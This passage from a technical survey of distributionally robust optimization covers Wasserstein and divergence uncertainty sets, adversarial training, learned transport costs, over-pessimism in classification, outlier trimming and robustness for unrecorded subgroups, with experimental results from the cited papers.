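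The certificate covers only small changes. For handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues set γ to about 0.37. The adversary maximizes the loss minus γ times the squared distance moved, so an image whose loss rises by 0.1 has moved by at most √(0.1/0.37), or 0.52. By comparison, turning one black pixel white is a move of 1. Even with this γ, the adversary's objective was concave for only 98% of the training images, and halving γ made it non-concave for more than 10%. On such images, gradient ascent can miss the worst point, so the computed bound may be too low.

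Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that realistic networks can hardly ever meet the condition that makes the problem solvable. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, known upper bounds on how fast the output can change are around a million, and the rate at which the slope changes is generally even harder to bound. A transport penalty large enough to guarantee the condition would keep every example close to its original position, so the robust loss would be almost the same as the ordinary loss and most of the robustness would be lost.

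When the penalty on moving examples is lower, gradient ascent can also waste the adversary's budget. If swapping the destinations of two moved examples would reduce the total squared distance, the adversary could have produced the same distribution with a smaller budget. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the best adversary never leaves such a swap available, although running ascent separately from each example often does. One of their remedies reassigns destinations between rounds of ascent, and the other computes all the moves with a single network built so that no such swap exists. The second remedy gave the most robust models overall on small photographs and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters.

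### Digits and a balancing pole

In the digit experiment, Sinha and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and three existing defenses against small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. All five classifiers reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. Their method made the fewest errors under small attacks. When the researchers allowed larger changes in training and testing, it did worse than the other defenses, especially against attacks that could alter every pixel by a fixed amount.

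They also trained an agent to balance a pole by pushing a cart left or right. During training, an adversary could shift the state that followed each push, at a price. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics and recorded how many steps the pole stayed up, with a maximum of 400:

| Change in testing | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
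| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These gains are much larger than those on digits, and no certificate covers changes of this kind. Distance in the state space seems to suit the task, because a heavier pole or stronger gravity changes where the pole is after each push. But the agent stored its values in a table, so the experiment provides little evidence about neural networks.

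### Adversarial training as a special case

The usual defense against small changes to an image is *adversarial training*, which minimizes the average of the worst loss within a fixed distance δ of each example:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\|u\|\le\delta}\ell(\theta;x_i+u,\,y_i).$$

This is also a Wasserstein problem, with a transport cost that is zero for moves of up to δ and infinite for longer moves or changes of label. A ball of any finite radius contains exactly the distributions that result from moving each example by at most δ and keeping its label. Because these moves have zero transport cost, the adversary moves every example to the point within δ where the loss is highest.

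Under the squared-distance cost, by contrast, the examples share a budget. With a radius of δ², the adversary can move every example by δ, or leave 99 out of 100 in place and move the last one by 10δ. The robust loss is therefore at least as large as in adversarial training. In practice the two methods are often hard to tell apart. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, for example, implements its Wasserstein step with projected gradient ascent on each input, which is the standard algorithm for adversarial training.

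### Pixel distance and learned features

Both versions need a measure of distance between images, and distance in pixels is a poor guide to what might change in deployment. For example, a digit image may have 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A slight blur that changes 100 pixels by 0.3 has a squared distance of 9. A speckle that changes every pixel by 0.03 has a squared distance of only 0.7, although an adversary can choose its pattern to do the most damage. A ball wide enough to include a slightly blurred copy of every image therefore also includes much stronger speckles, which no camera would produce.

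Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, measured distance in the features that the network computes in its last hidden layer. If g(x) is the vector of these features, the cost of changing x to x′ is

$$\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2,$$

and labels stay fixed. The adversary can then change the pixels a great deal, for instance by adding color to a gray image, as long as the features stay similar. Training alternates between updating the model and adding altered copies of the images to the dataset.

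Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested on four other collections, none of which they used in training. With γ = 1, the accuracies were:

| Test digits | Ordinary training | One round of alteration | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed house numbers | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| Handwritten digits on photographs | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Synthetic digits | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
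| Handwritten digits from mail | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Accuracy rose on the three collections that differ most from the training images and fell slightly on the most similar one. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to optimizing for worst cases far from the training data.

It is less clear that the feature distance produced the gains. Accuracy on house numbers after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%, with no clear trend, as γ varied from one millionth to 10,000. If γ hardly matters, something else probably limits how far the examples move, perhaps the number of ascent steps. In a direct comparison, feature distance did better than pixel distance, but both used the same γ, which need not allow the same amount of movement under each.

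The task was to label the object at each pixel in simulated street scenes, and the score was the average overlap between predicted and true regions. For a network trained on highway scenes at night and tested in a city, the score rose from 11.7% to 20.5%, averaged over five weather and lighting conditions. For another, trained on spring scenes in the city and tested on the highway, it fell from 15.8% to 13.5%.

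### An object feature and a background feature

A linear classifier with two features shows exactly how the cost changes what robust training prefers. Let one feature describe the object in a photograph and the other its background, and define the distance between two photographs as

$$\sqrt{4\,(\Delta_{\text{object}})^2+0.25\,(\Delta_{\text{background}})^2}.$$

Moving the object feature by one unit costs 2, and moving the background feature by one unit costs 0.5. The penalty in logistic regression is ε times the dual norm of the weights, which here is

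$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\beta_{\text{object}}^2}{4}+\frac{\beta_{\text{background}}^2}{0.25}}.$$

A weight of 1 on the object alone adds a penalty of 0.5ε, while the same weight on the background alone adds 2ε. With a budget of 0.1 per photograph, the adversary can shift each background by 0.2 but each object by only 0.05. The penalty for relying on a feature is therefore larger when its transport cost is lower.

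In the earlier bird data without mismatched backgrounds, equal costs favored model B, which relies on the background, over model S, which relies on the shape, at every radius. B's ordinary loss is 0.109 lower than S's. The new costs add a penalty of ε to S's loss and 4ε to B's, so S has the lower worst-case loss once ε exceeds 0.036.

Only the ratio of the two costs gives information about the shift, because doubling both costs has the same effect as halving the radius. The formula works just as well with the two costs swapped, and it then favors B even more strongly than ordinary training does.

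### Learning the cost from the training data

Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, take the cost from the labeled training data. They use a squared distance

$$d_\Lambda^2(x,x')=(x-x')^\top\Lambda\,(x-x')$$

and choose the matrix Λ by *metric learning*, which looks for a distance that puts examples with the same label close together and examples with different labels far apart. One version minimizes the total squared distance between nearby pairs with the same label, while keeping the total for pairs with different labels above a fixed value. If the label depends only on the first of two features, the procedure makes that feature expensive to move and the other cheap. The adversary then mostly disturbs the uninformative feature. Blanchet and colleagues show that a weighted distance can reproduce ridge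 regression with a separate penalty for each coefficient, and they report better results than a wide range of standard estimators.

This makes sense for protection against overfitting, where later data resemble the training data and the same features still predict the label. It can fail badly when the relation between a feature and the label changes. Suppose the images in the bird data vary slightly around their class average, equally in shape and background, and the transport cost can weight each feature but not combine them. Without mismatches, the two classes are 2 units apart in shape and 4 units apart in background. Applied to all pairs of images, the metric-learning criterion puts all the weight on the background, because the background separates the classes better. The adversary could then change the birds at zero transport cost, while every change of background would have a positive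 cost. Robust training would therefore reject the shape and keep the background, which is the cue that fails in deployment.

Better estimation doesn't solve this problem. A follow-up, *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), obtains the cost by solving a robust optimization problem. That can protect against errors in fitting the cost, but if every background in the training data matches, the data contain no evidence that the background is unreliable. The features used by Volpi and colleagues raise the same concern, because the network learns them from images that may contain such shortcuts. If the features encode the background, changing it has a high transport cost.

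### Stable and unstable features

One way out is to collect training data under several conditions, or *environments*, and see which relations change between them. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, give each feature a weight of at least 1 in the transport cost. They choose the weights w to make

$$\text{average loss over the environments}+\alpha\times(\text{highest loss}-\text{lowest loss})$$

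as small as possible for the model that robust training produces with those weights. The algorithm alternates between updating the model and updating w. If reliance on the background makes the loss differ between environments, backgrounds should stay cheap to move while the object becomes expensive.

In a simulation, Liu and colleagues made the target depend on five stable features and generated five unstable ones from the target itself. The unstable features became less informative from one environment to the next. They trained on the first three environments and tested on seven more. For comparison they included *invariant risk minimization*, which looks for a predictor that is optimal in every training environment at once. The average prediction errors were:

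| Method | First training environment | Last test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.281 | 0.824 |
| Wasserstein ball, equal costs | 0.282 | 1.165 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| Wasserstein ball, learned costs | 0.324 | 0.458 |

The ball with equal costs did worse than using no robustness. Liu and colleagues saw why such a ball can perform poorly in a simpler simulation with one stable and one unstable feature. As the radius grew, the equal-cost ball shrank the coefficients of both features, whereas the learned costs shrank mainly the unstable one.

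The trade-off was similar for house prices. When trained on houses built from 1900 to 1919, the model with learned costs did somewhat worse than its robust competitors on houses from the earliest periods but better than all of them on later ones.

Liu and colleagues tested classifiers on digits whose color predicted the label in training but was misleading in testing. Ordinary training reached 8.5% accuracy, equal costs 48% and learned costs 57%. Random guessing would give 50%, while a classifier that read the shapes perfectly could have reached about 80%, because the researchers had flipped a fifth of the labels at random. The learned costs largely removed the harm from the color cue, but the model still made little use of the shapes.

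Liu and colleagues also prove that their set lies inside the equal-cost set of the same radius, because every weight must be at least 1 and raising transport costs can't add distributions to the set. This doesn't show that the remaining distributions are the ones likely to occur. For that, they assume that some features have the same relation to the target in every environment, including future ones, and that the other features add no information once these are known. The training environments must also differ in how those other features relate to the target. If waterbirds appear on water in all of them, relying on the background creates no gap in loss between environments, and minimizing the average loss favors giving the background a higher weight.

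Tuning raises the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues choose their settings on validation data from the training environments, which may favor a model that relies on the wrong cue. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* also found that the preferred robustness method varied with the validation data, the task and the measure of success.

### Costs from outside the training data

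Researchers have recently learned transport costs for two different purposes. Wu, Ning and Shi study controllers for systems with random disturbances in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025). They adjust the matrix in the transport cost to improve the controller's performance across a range of starting states. They also adapt the radius to the matrix, so that the set still contains the true distribution of disturbances with high probability. In a numerical example and an inventory problem, their controllers did better than those with equal costs in all directions. The circularity does less harm here because they assume that future disturbances follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, so their set only has to cover sampling error.

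For shifts between populations, *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Si and Liu, 2026) uses a direction θ in feature space that carries most of the predictive signal, estimated from other datasets or related tasks. It adds λ(θ · (x − x′))² to the squared distance, which increases the transport cost of movement along θ. If θ has length 1, the penalty on a coefficient in that direction shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ), so λ = 3 halves it, just as a weight of 4 on the object did. At λ = ∞, the coefficient along θ has no penalty. With several directions, each has its own λ, and cross-validation on the target data can lower λ for the unhelpful ones.

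Wang and colleagues simulated 12 settings in which the coefficients of future populations shared a component with those of the current one. Their method's average error on the future populations was 25.7% lower than with a standard Wasserstein ball and 16.0% lower than with the best competing transfer method. They also predicted the levels of nine proteins in human bone marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes, using 360 cells for training and validation and taking the directions from four other batches of cells. For more than half of the proteins, the share of variance explained was over 0.1 higher than with a standard Wasserstein ball. The test cells came from the same batches as the 360, so this gain reflects better use of scarce data rather than robustness to a later shift.

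In a linear model whose coefficients change mainly at right angles to the true directions, the new cost gives confidence regions that are more likely to contain a future population's coefficients. Wang and colleagues prove that this advantage remains when the directions are estimated with error, provided the angle between the estimated and true directions is small enough. Outside data help only if they lack the misleading cue. If the other photographs also show waterbirds on water, the estimated directions will again give background changes a high transport cost.

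## Over-pessimism in classification and sensitivity to outliers (from 2018)

A divergence ball needs no transport cost, but it lets the adversary reweight each example separately, which can cancel the benefit of robust training in classification. Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a divergence ball of any radius, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, except that classifiers can tie at 100% worst-case error. Robust training with a smooth loss does change the model, but it also makes it more sensitive to outliers, such as examples with wrong labels.

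### The error rate under a divergence ball

Suppose a classifier misclassifies a share p of the training distribution. Its loss is 1 on the errors and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary can increase the expected loss only by raising the total probability of the errors from p to some p′. Because f is convex, the adversary reaches a given p′ with the smallest divergence by giving every error the same likelihood ratio, p′/p, and every correct example the ratio (1 − p′)/(1 − p). The largest possible p′ therefore depends on p and the radius but not on which examples the classifier gets wrong.

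For the chi-square divergence, the cost of this reweighting simplifies to (p′ − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, set it equal to ρ and obtain the robust error:

$$p'=p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}\quad\text{if } p<\frac{1}{1+2\rho},\qquad p'=1\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the variance expansion again, because a loss that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The robust error rises with p until it reaches 1, so a classifier with a lower ordinary error never has a higher robust error. The same holds for CVaR, where the robust error is p/α, capped at 1.

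In the earlier two-group example, when only the groups' shares could change, raising the minority's share to 50% was enough to make model B the robust choice. A chi-square ball with ρ = 0.89 is just large enough to include that shift. But over the whole ball, the robust errors are 45.7% for A and 51.4% for B, so the robust choice is A, the model with the lower ordinary error. The adversary can raise each model's error more by upweighting that model's misclassified examples in both groups than by enlarging the minority, and slightly more than half of A's errors are in the majority.

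On the sample, a classifier that minimizes the ordinary error therefore also minimizes the robust error. Hu and colleagues point out that this affects tuning as well, since someone who chooses a regularization penalty by its robust error will pick the value with the lowest ordinary error.

### Training with a smooth loss

In practice, classifiers learn by minimizing a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function such as the logistic loss that replaces the error rate. The ranking argument does not cover surrogate losses, so Hu and colleagues proved two more theorems.

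One theorem assumes that the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can use any function as its model. For a differentiable f and the usual losses, including logistic loss and cross-entropy, at least one solution of the robust problem predicts the most common label for every input, as ordinary training does, and with the KL divergence every solution makes these predictions.

To see why, suppose that 70% of the examples with a certain input have label 1 and 30% have label −1. The learner would predict −1 only if the adversary made that label more common. But the learner's loss would then be higher on label 1, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by shifting weight back to it. This shift would need no extra budget because it would make the two likelihood ratios more equal. The adversary therefore at most makes the labels equally common, in which case the learner's best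 response is to give each label a probability of one half.

Some classifiers in the experiments came close to this point. On Adult, a dataset of census records, training with a KL ball of radius 0.5 lowered the worst-case logistic loss from 1.28 to 0.69, which is about the loss (log 2) of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half for every input. The error rate barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%, but the loss on unshifted data rose from 0.33 to 0.65, so the robust model's probabilities were much less informative than the ordinary model's.

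The other theorem applies to finite data and to any differentiable model with a single output, including neural networks. Robust training weights each example by a non-decreasing function h of its loss ℓ. Hu and colleagues show that every stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, whose slope is h(ℓ) times the original slope. If the loss is convex and the model is linear, the same parameters minimize both objectives.

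For logistic regression with a KL ball, the steeper loss is the exponential loss e^(−m) at the radius where λ = 1, with m denoting the margin. The adversary's weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), which equals 1 + e^(−m) at that radius, and multiplying the logistic slope by this factor gives the slope of the exponential loss. Robust logistic regression at that radius is therefore ordinary training with the exponential loss, also a standard surrogate for the error rate. The two losses differ most on confident mistakes. At a margin of −3, the logistic loss is 3.05 and the exponential loss is 20.1.

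Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification. This is a little too strong for models that cannot fit the data well. Duchi and Namkoong's linear classifiers found more of the rare amino acid strings after robust training, which is consistent with the theorems but doesn't follow from them. In regression, training and testing usually use the same loss, so a steeper loss can actually make the model more robust, but Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can then distort the model badly.

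### Letting only group shares change

The proofs all rely on the adversary's freedom to give each example its own weight. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose sorting the training data into groups and letting the adversary change only the groups' shares, so that all members of a group have the same likelihood ratio. The user has to choose the groups from knowledge of what might shift. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping by class label, by finer categories within a class, or by the time and place of data collection.

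Let q_g be a group's share of the training data, R_g its error rate and R the overall error rate. For the chi-square divergence and a radius small enough to leave every group some weight, the robust error is

$$R+\sqrt{2\rho\sum_g q_g\,(R_g-R)^2}.$$

Only differences between groups now add to the ordinary error. In the two-group example with ρ = 0.89, the second term is 14 percentage points for A and 2 for B. The robust errors are then 22.5% for A and 12.5% for B, so B becomes the robust choice.

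Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear models and 50 random splits into training and test data. The KL radius was 0.5 both in training and in the worst-case test. Each cell below gives the error on unshifted test data, followed by the worst-case error when only group shares change:

| Data and groups | Ordinary training | Plain KL ball | Only group shares change |
|---|---|---|---|
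| Census records, by class | 15.3% / 30.4% | 15.4% / 30.4% | 18.7% / 19.1% |
| Satellite images, by class | 25.2% / 39.5% | 30.8% / 47.9% | 32.2% / 39.6% |
| Letters, by class | 14.3% / 36.6% | 15.2% / 34.7% | 19.3% / 22.5% |
| Letters in two classes, by letter | 17.5% / 52.1% | 28.0% / 60.1% | 34.2% / 43.0% |

On the census data, the restricted adversary raised the ordinary error by 3.4 points and lowered the worst-case error by 11.3 points. The plain ball didn't help on this data. It had a higher worst-case error than ordinary training in nine of the twelve comparisons, eight of which were by class and four by finer category.

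The worst-case test uses the same groups and radius as the restricted method, so, as Hu and colleagues say, that method is expected to do well on it. Good results there don't show that real class shares move this far. For satellite images grouped by class, the method brought no such gain, and the ordinary error rose by 7 points. For letters grouped by letter, the ordinary error nearly doubled. Over-pessimism can therefore return if the chosen groups or radius allow for more change than occurs. Later work developed other uncertainty sets that limit the adversary to subpopulations.

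### The same training, but more data

Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that reaching a given robust error can take far more data than reaching the same ordinary error, even though ordinary training already minimizes the robust error on the sample. This is because the robust error rises very steeply when the ordinary error p is small. For the chi-square divergence with ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of 1% corresponds to a robust error of about 11%. To bring the robust error down to 1%, the classifier needs an ordinary error of about 0.01%.

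Assume first that some classifier in the chosen class makes no errors at all. For the Cressie–Read divergences with k > 1, the number of examples needed for a robust error of at most a is then, apart from a constant that depends on k,

$$\max\Big\{\frac1a,\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{a^{k_*}}\Big\}\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Here δ is the allowed probability of failure and d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Halving the target a doubles the data needed for ordinary error but quadruples it for the chi-square ball.

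With noisy labels, or a class that contains no perfect classifier, the ordinary sample requirement already grows as 1/a². The robust requirement has the same exponent when k ≥ 2, though it also grows with ρ. For smaller k, the exponent rises to k\*. Ordinary training achieves all of these rates up to logarithmic factors, and matching lower bounds show that no other method can do much better. Unlike earlier bounds for the same problem, these hold for every class with a finite VC dimension and approach the ordinary bounds as ρ goes to zero. The practical advice for anyone who wants a low robust error in this sense is to train as usual and collect more data.

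Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the case of KL divergence open. A KL ball magnifies rare errors so much that the amount of data needed may not be polynomial in 1/a. With ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error of one in a million becomes a robust error of 5.1% under the KL ball, compared with 0.1% under the chi-square ball. To have a robust error of 1% under KL, the classifier would have to make fewer than one error in 10²⁴ examples.

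### Why wrong labels attract weight

A classifier that always predicts the true label still has a high loss on every mislabeled example. If 1% of the labels are wrong, its measured error is 1%, but its robust error over a chi-square ball of radius 0.89 is 14.3%, all of it from the wrong labels. With a surrogate loss, the problem can grow during training, because losses on mislabeled examples rise as the model becomes more confident in the right answers.

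In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will commit another crime within two years. They trained small neural networks on 5,049 records and measured accuracy on average and in the worst of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Training with CVaR or a chi-square ball gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on both measures. Accuracy also fluctuated during training while the robust loss fell steadily, so the optimizer was not the cause.

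The researchers then removed 1,000 records in five rounds, each time training an ordinary model and dropping the 200 records with the highest loss. On the remaining data, robust training was stable and did well. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but both robust methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

The flipped labels are the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. The first step removed a fifth of the records, but even the best methods reached only about 69% accuracy on this task, so many of those records may have been correct but described people whose behavior the inputs could not predict. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may also remove records that are not outliers.

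### Trimming the highest losses

To combine the two kinds of robustness, Zhai and colleagues assume that a share ω of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution and the rest from the clean distribution. Kuhn and colleagues trace this contamination model to Peter Huber's 1964 work. Zhai and colleagues' method is called distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO). To minimize the robust loss, it first removes the share ω of the data with the highest loss under the current model. The adversary then reweights the remaining data.

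Each DORO training step takes a batch of examples, sorts them by loss and drops those with the highest losses. It then finds the cutoff τ in the dual formula for the remaining examples and updates the model. For the losses 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, CVaR at α = 0.4 is 2. If DORO trims one example in five, it drops the example with a loss of 3, and CVaR on the other four is 1.

If the loss has a bounded fourth moment, the solution's excess robust loss on the clean distribution is at most of order ω^(3/4) for CVaR and ω^(1/4) for a chi-square ball, where ω is the fraction of outliers. With 1% outliers, these powers are 0.03 and 0.32, so the chi-square ball is much more sensitive to outliers. No method that uses only the contaminated data can improve on either rate.

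Zhai and colleagues also give a bound on the loss of the worst group, which can be no smaller than

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}},$$

where α is the smallest group's share and σ limits the root mean square of the loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality already limits every group's average loss to σ/√α. The new bound can therefore improve on this only if outliers are less than about one ninth as common as members of the smallest group.

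The larger experiments used the image and language networks of the time. One task was to recognize blond hair in the CelebA collection of face photographs, and another was to detect toxic comments in the CivilComments dataset. Each had 16 overlapping groups. The accuracies in the worst group were:

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
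| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in every comparison, although the gain for the chi-square ball on CelebA was well within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. With CVaR on CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between passes through the data fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, still about twice the 8.6 points under ordinary training. With the chi-square ball, average accuracy on CelebA was 83.9% without trimming and 82.2% with it, far below the 95.0% under ordinary training.

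*DORO*'s guarantees apply to the exact minimizer of its objective. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object that nobody has shown the training algorithm gets close to that minimizer, and that the theory does not reproduce the classical guarantees of robust statistics when there is no shift. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adopts the same kind of trimming for an objective that is averse to ambiguity but does not directly optimize for the worst case, because that objective also tends to overemphasize outliers.

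### Outlier-robust Wasserstein sets

Nietert and coworkers dealt with outliers in 2023 by enlarging a Wasserstein ball. Their set contains every distribution Q that satisfies

$$\min_{R:\ \mathrm{TV}(P,R)\le\omega} W(R,Q)\ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that one has to reassign to turn P into R. If contamination has altered at most a share ω of the clean distribution, and the deployment distribution lies within ε of the clean one, the set contains the deployment distribution. The robust loss is then a valid upper bound on the deployment loss.

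However, enlarging the set gives the adversary more options, and the adversary has no reason to discard an outlier with a high loss. Li and colleagues prove that as ε goes to zero, the robust loss becomes a variant of CVaR. With the five losses above and ω = 20%, this adversary drops one of the zeros, which raises the average from 1 to 1.25. Someone who suspected that the loss of 3 was an outlier would drop it instead, which would lower the average to 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore consider the set better suited to outliers in deployment than in training. They add that the set's error bounds get worse as the dimension of the data grows.

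Their own method treats the two problems separately. An adversary may replace a share ω of the training examples with anything, and the deployment distribution may lie anywhere in a Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution. For linear models with fixed labels and suitable losses, such as the logistic loss, the Wasserstein ball again reduces to a penalty on the weights. The only remaining difficulty is minimizing an average over clean data when some of the data are corrupt. The algorithm estimates the average it needs at each step with a robust estimator, whose error stays bounded whatever values the corrupt points take.

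The excess robust loss of the resulting model is at most of order

$$\sigma\,\|\beta^*\|\,\sqrt{\omega},$$

where β\* is the best weight vector and σ limits the spread of the clean inputs in every direction. The bound has no factor for the dimension d, although the number of examples must grow roughly as d/ω. With ε = 0, the problem reduces to standard outlier-robust learning, and with ω = 0 it reduces to the usual Wasserstein problem.

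This solution is sound, but it covers only linear models and shifts in the inputs. As the bird data showed, a penalty on the model's weights does not necessarily favor a model that works for a rare group. The method avoids the conflict between outliers and rare groups because it never gives high-loss examples extra weight.

### Rare groups and wrong labels

Suppose ten of 1,000 bird photographs are labeled "waterbird" and have a land background. They may be waterbirds on land or mislabeled landbirds. In either case, a classifier that relies on the background has the same high loss on them. Training should give the ten images more weight if the labels are right and drop them if the labels are wrong, but a method that uses only the losses must treat both cases alike. CVaR raises their weight, and DORO removes them if it trims at least 1% of the data.

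The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the photographs, so CVaR covers that group only if α is at most 0.008. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the data are outliers. If these have the highest losses, they take up five eighths of the worst 0.8%. This may be why the best results came with values of α between 0.1 and 0.3, which reduce the outliers' share but lose the guarantee for the smallest group.

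As the researchers increased the trimmed share, worst-group accuracy rose until the share reached 0.5% and then fell. A plausible explanation is that DORO removed mostly outliers at small shares and more of the examples the model needed at larger ones, but the researchers did not identify the trimmed photographs.

Zhai and colleagues did use information beyond the losses in their experiments, choosing α, ω and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They also tried selecting models without those labels, for example by the lowest CVaR or trimmed CVaR, but found none of the rules satisfactory. A person can settle the question by looking at the ten bird photographs, and group labels can help by showing whether removing high-loss examples hurts a real group. Losses are even less useful for large networks, which can fit every training example, including mislabeled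 ones.

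## Sets limited to covariate shifts and subpopulations (from 2018)

In a plain divergence ball, the adversary can pick out any set of hard examples, including mislabeled ones. From 2018, researchers built sets that let the adversary change only the shares of subpopulations or only the distribution of inputs. Both kinds of set reduce over-pessimism, but they exclude many or all shifts in how labels depend on inputs.

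### A bound for groups that nobody has recorded

The operators of a speech recognizer often don't know which users belong to a minority with an unusual accent. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, wanted to protect such groups anyway. They assume that the training distribution is a mixture of groups, P = Σ α_k P_k, with unknown shares and unknown members. Their solution is a chi-square ball wide enough to contain the distribution of each group on its own. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, the radius in the scaling used here is

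$$\rho=\tfrac12\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2,$$

and no group's average loss exceeds the robust loss.

A smaller radius, ½(1/α − 1), is also enough. Restricting the data to one group gives a likelihood ratio L that averages 1 and never exceeds 1/α, so the average of L² is at most 1/α. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, the radius is 4.5 instead of 40.5.

The bound is closer to the true loss when losses vary less within groups. If every member of a 10% minority has a loss of 1 and everyone else has a loss of 0, the robust loss is also exactly 1. In the earlier two-group example, model A errs on 40% of the minority and model B on 15%, but their robust errors are 92% and 100% with ρ = 4.5, and both are 100% with ρ = 40.5. The bound is valid but useless for choosing between the models. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and connect it to Hu and colleagues' result on misclassified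 examples.

In training, they treat the cutoff τ in the dual formula as a setting to tune and minimize the average of (ℓ − τ)₊².

### Users who leave

A badly served group can also shrink. Let λ_k be the expected number of users from group k, b_k the number of new users who arrive in each round, and ν(R) the fraction of users who stay when their expected loss is R. The numbers then evolve as

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k)+b_k.$$

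In each round, the operator retrains the model on data from the current users. When a group has a higher loss, more of its users leave, so it supplies less data and gets a worse model in the next round.

Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with two groups whose data lie at −1 and 1. The model is a single number θ, the loss is (θ − z)², and a fraction e^(−R) of users stay. If the groups are equally large, ordinary training returns θ = 0, and 37% of each group stays. This balance is unstable. If one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below, θ moves to 0.01, slightly closer to the larger group, and the imbalance grows to 1.1% after the next round. It keeps growing until one group dominates. A robust learner whose ball covers both groups keeps θ at 0 whatever their sizes, so a 1% imbalance shrinks to 0.37%.

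They also prove a more general guarantee. For example, suppose that no group keeps more than 90% of its users from one round to the next, and that the minority supplies 20% of new arrivals. If the minority's share starts above 10%, it stays there as long as at least 80% of its users remain each round. A low enough robust loss ensures this retention rate, and the radius chosen for a 10% group then remains valid in the next round. They concede that the condition is hard to check in practice.

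The first test of the method was a simulation with two equally large groups. One classifier worked well for both, but the best classifier for either group alone did no better than chance on the other. With ordinary logistic regression, accuracy for one group fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs. Robust training kept it at about 80%.

The second experiment used an autocomplete keyboard and 366,361 tweets, which an earlier study had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple next-word models on mixtures with five different shares of African-American English. They paid 1,000 people to each retype ten tweets from one of the dialects and asked whether they would keep using the system. They used the answers to simulate which users would stay. Robust training raised the median satisfaction of minority users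 from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and their retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decrease for the majority.

The study used real survey answers but simulated the departures, and participants typed in a dialect the researchers assigned. Participants' comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, a preference the training loss did not measure. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the hard examples it emphasizes may not match the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

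### Changing only the inputs

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) narrowed the set by keeping the relation between input and label fixed. Their adversary chooses a subpopulation of inputs that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution. The likelihood ratio can therefore depend on x but not on y, and the expected loss under the shifted distribution Q is

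$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(x)\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(x)\,r(x)\big],\qquad r(x)=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\mid x\big].$$

All labels that can occur with the same input receive the same weight, so the second step averages the loss over them. The adversary can use only this average, r(x), to choose the weights, and the robust loss is the CVaR of r(x) instead of the CVaR of the individual losses.

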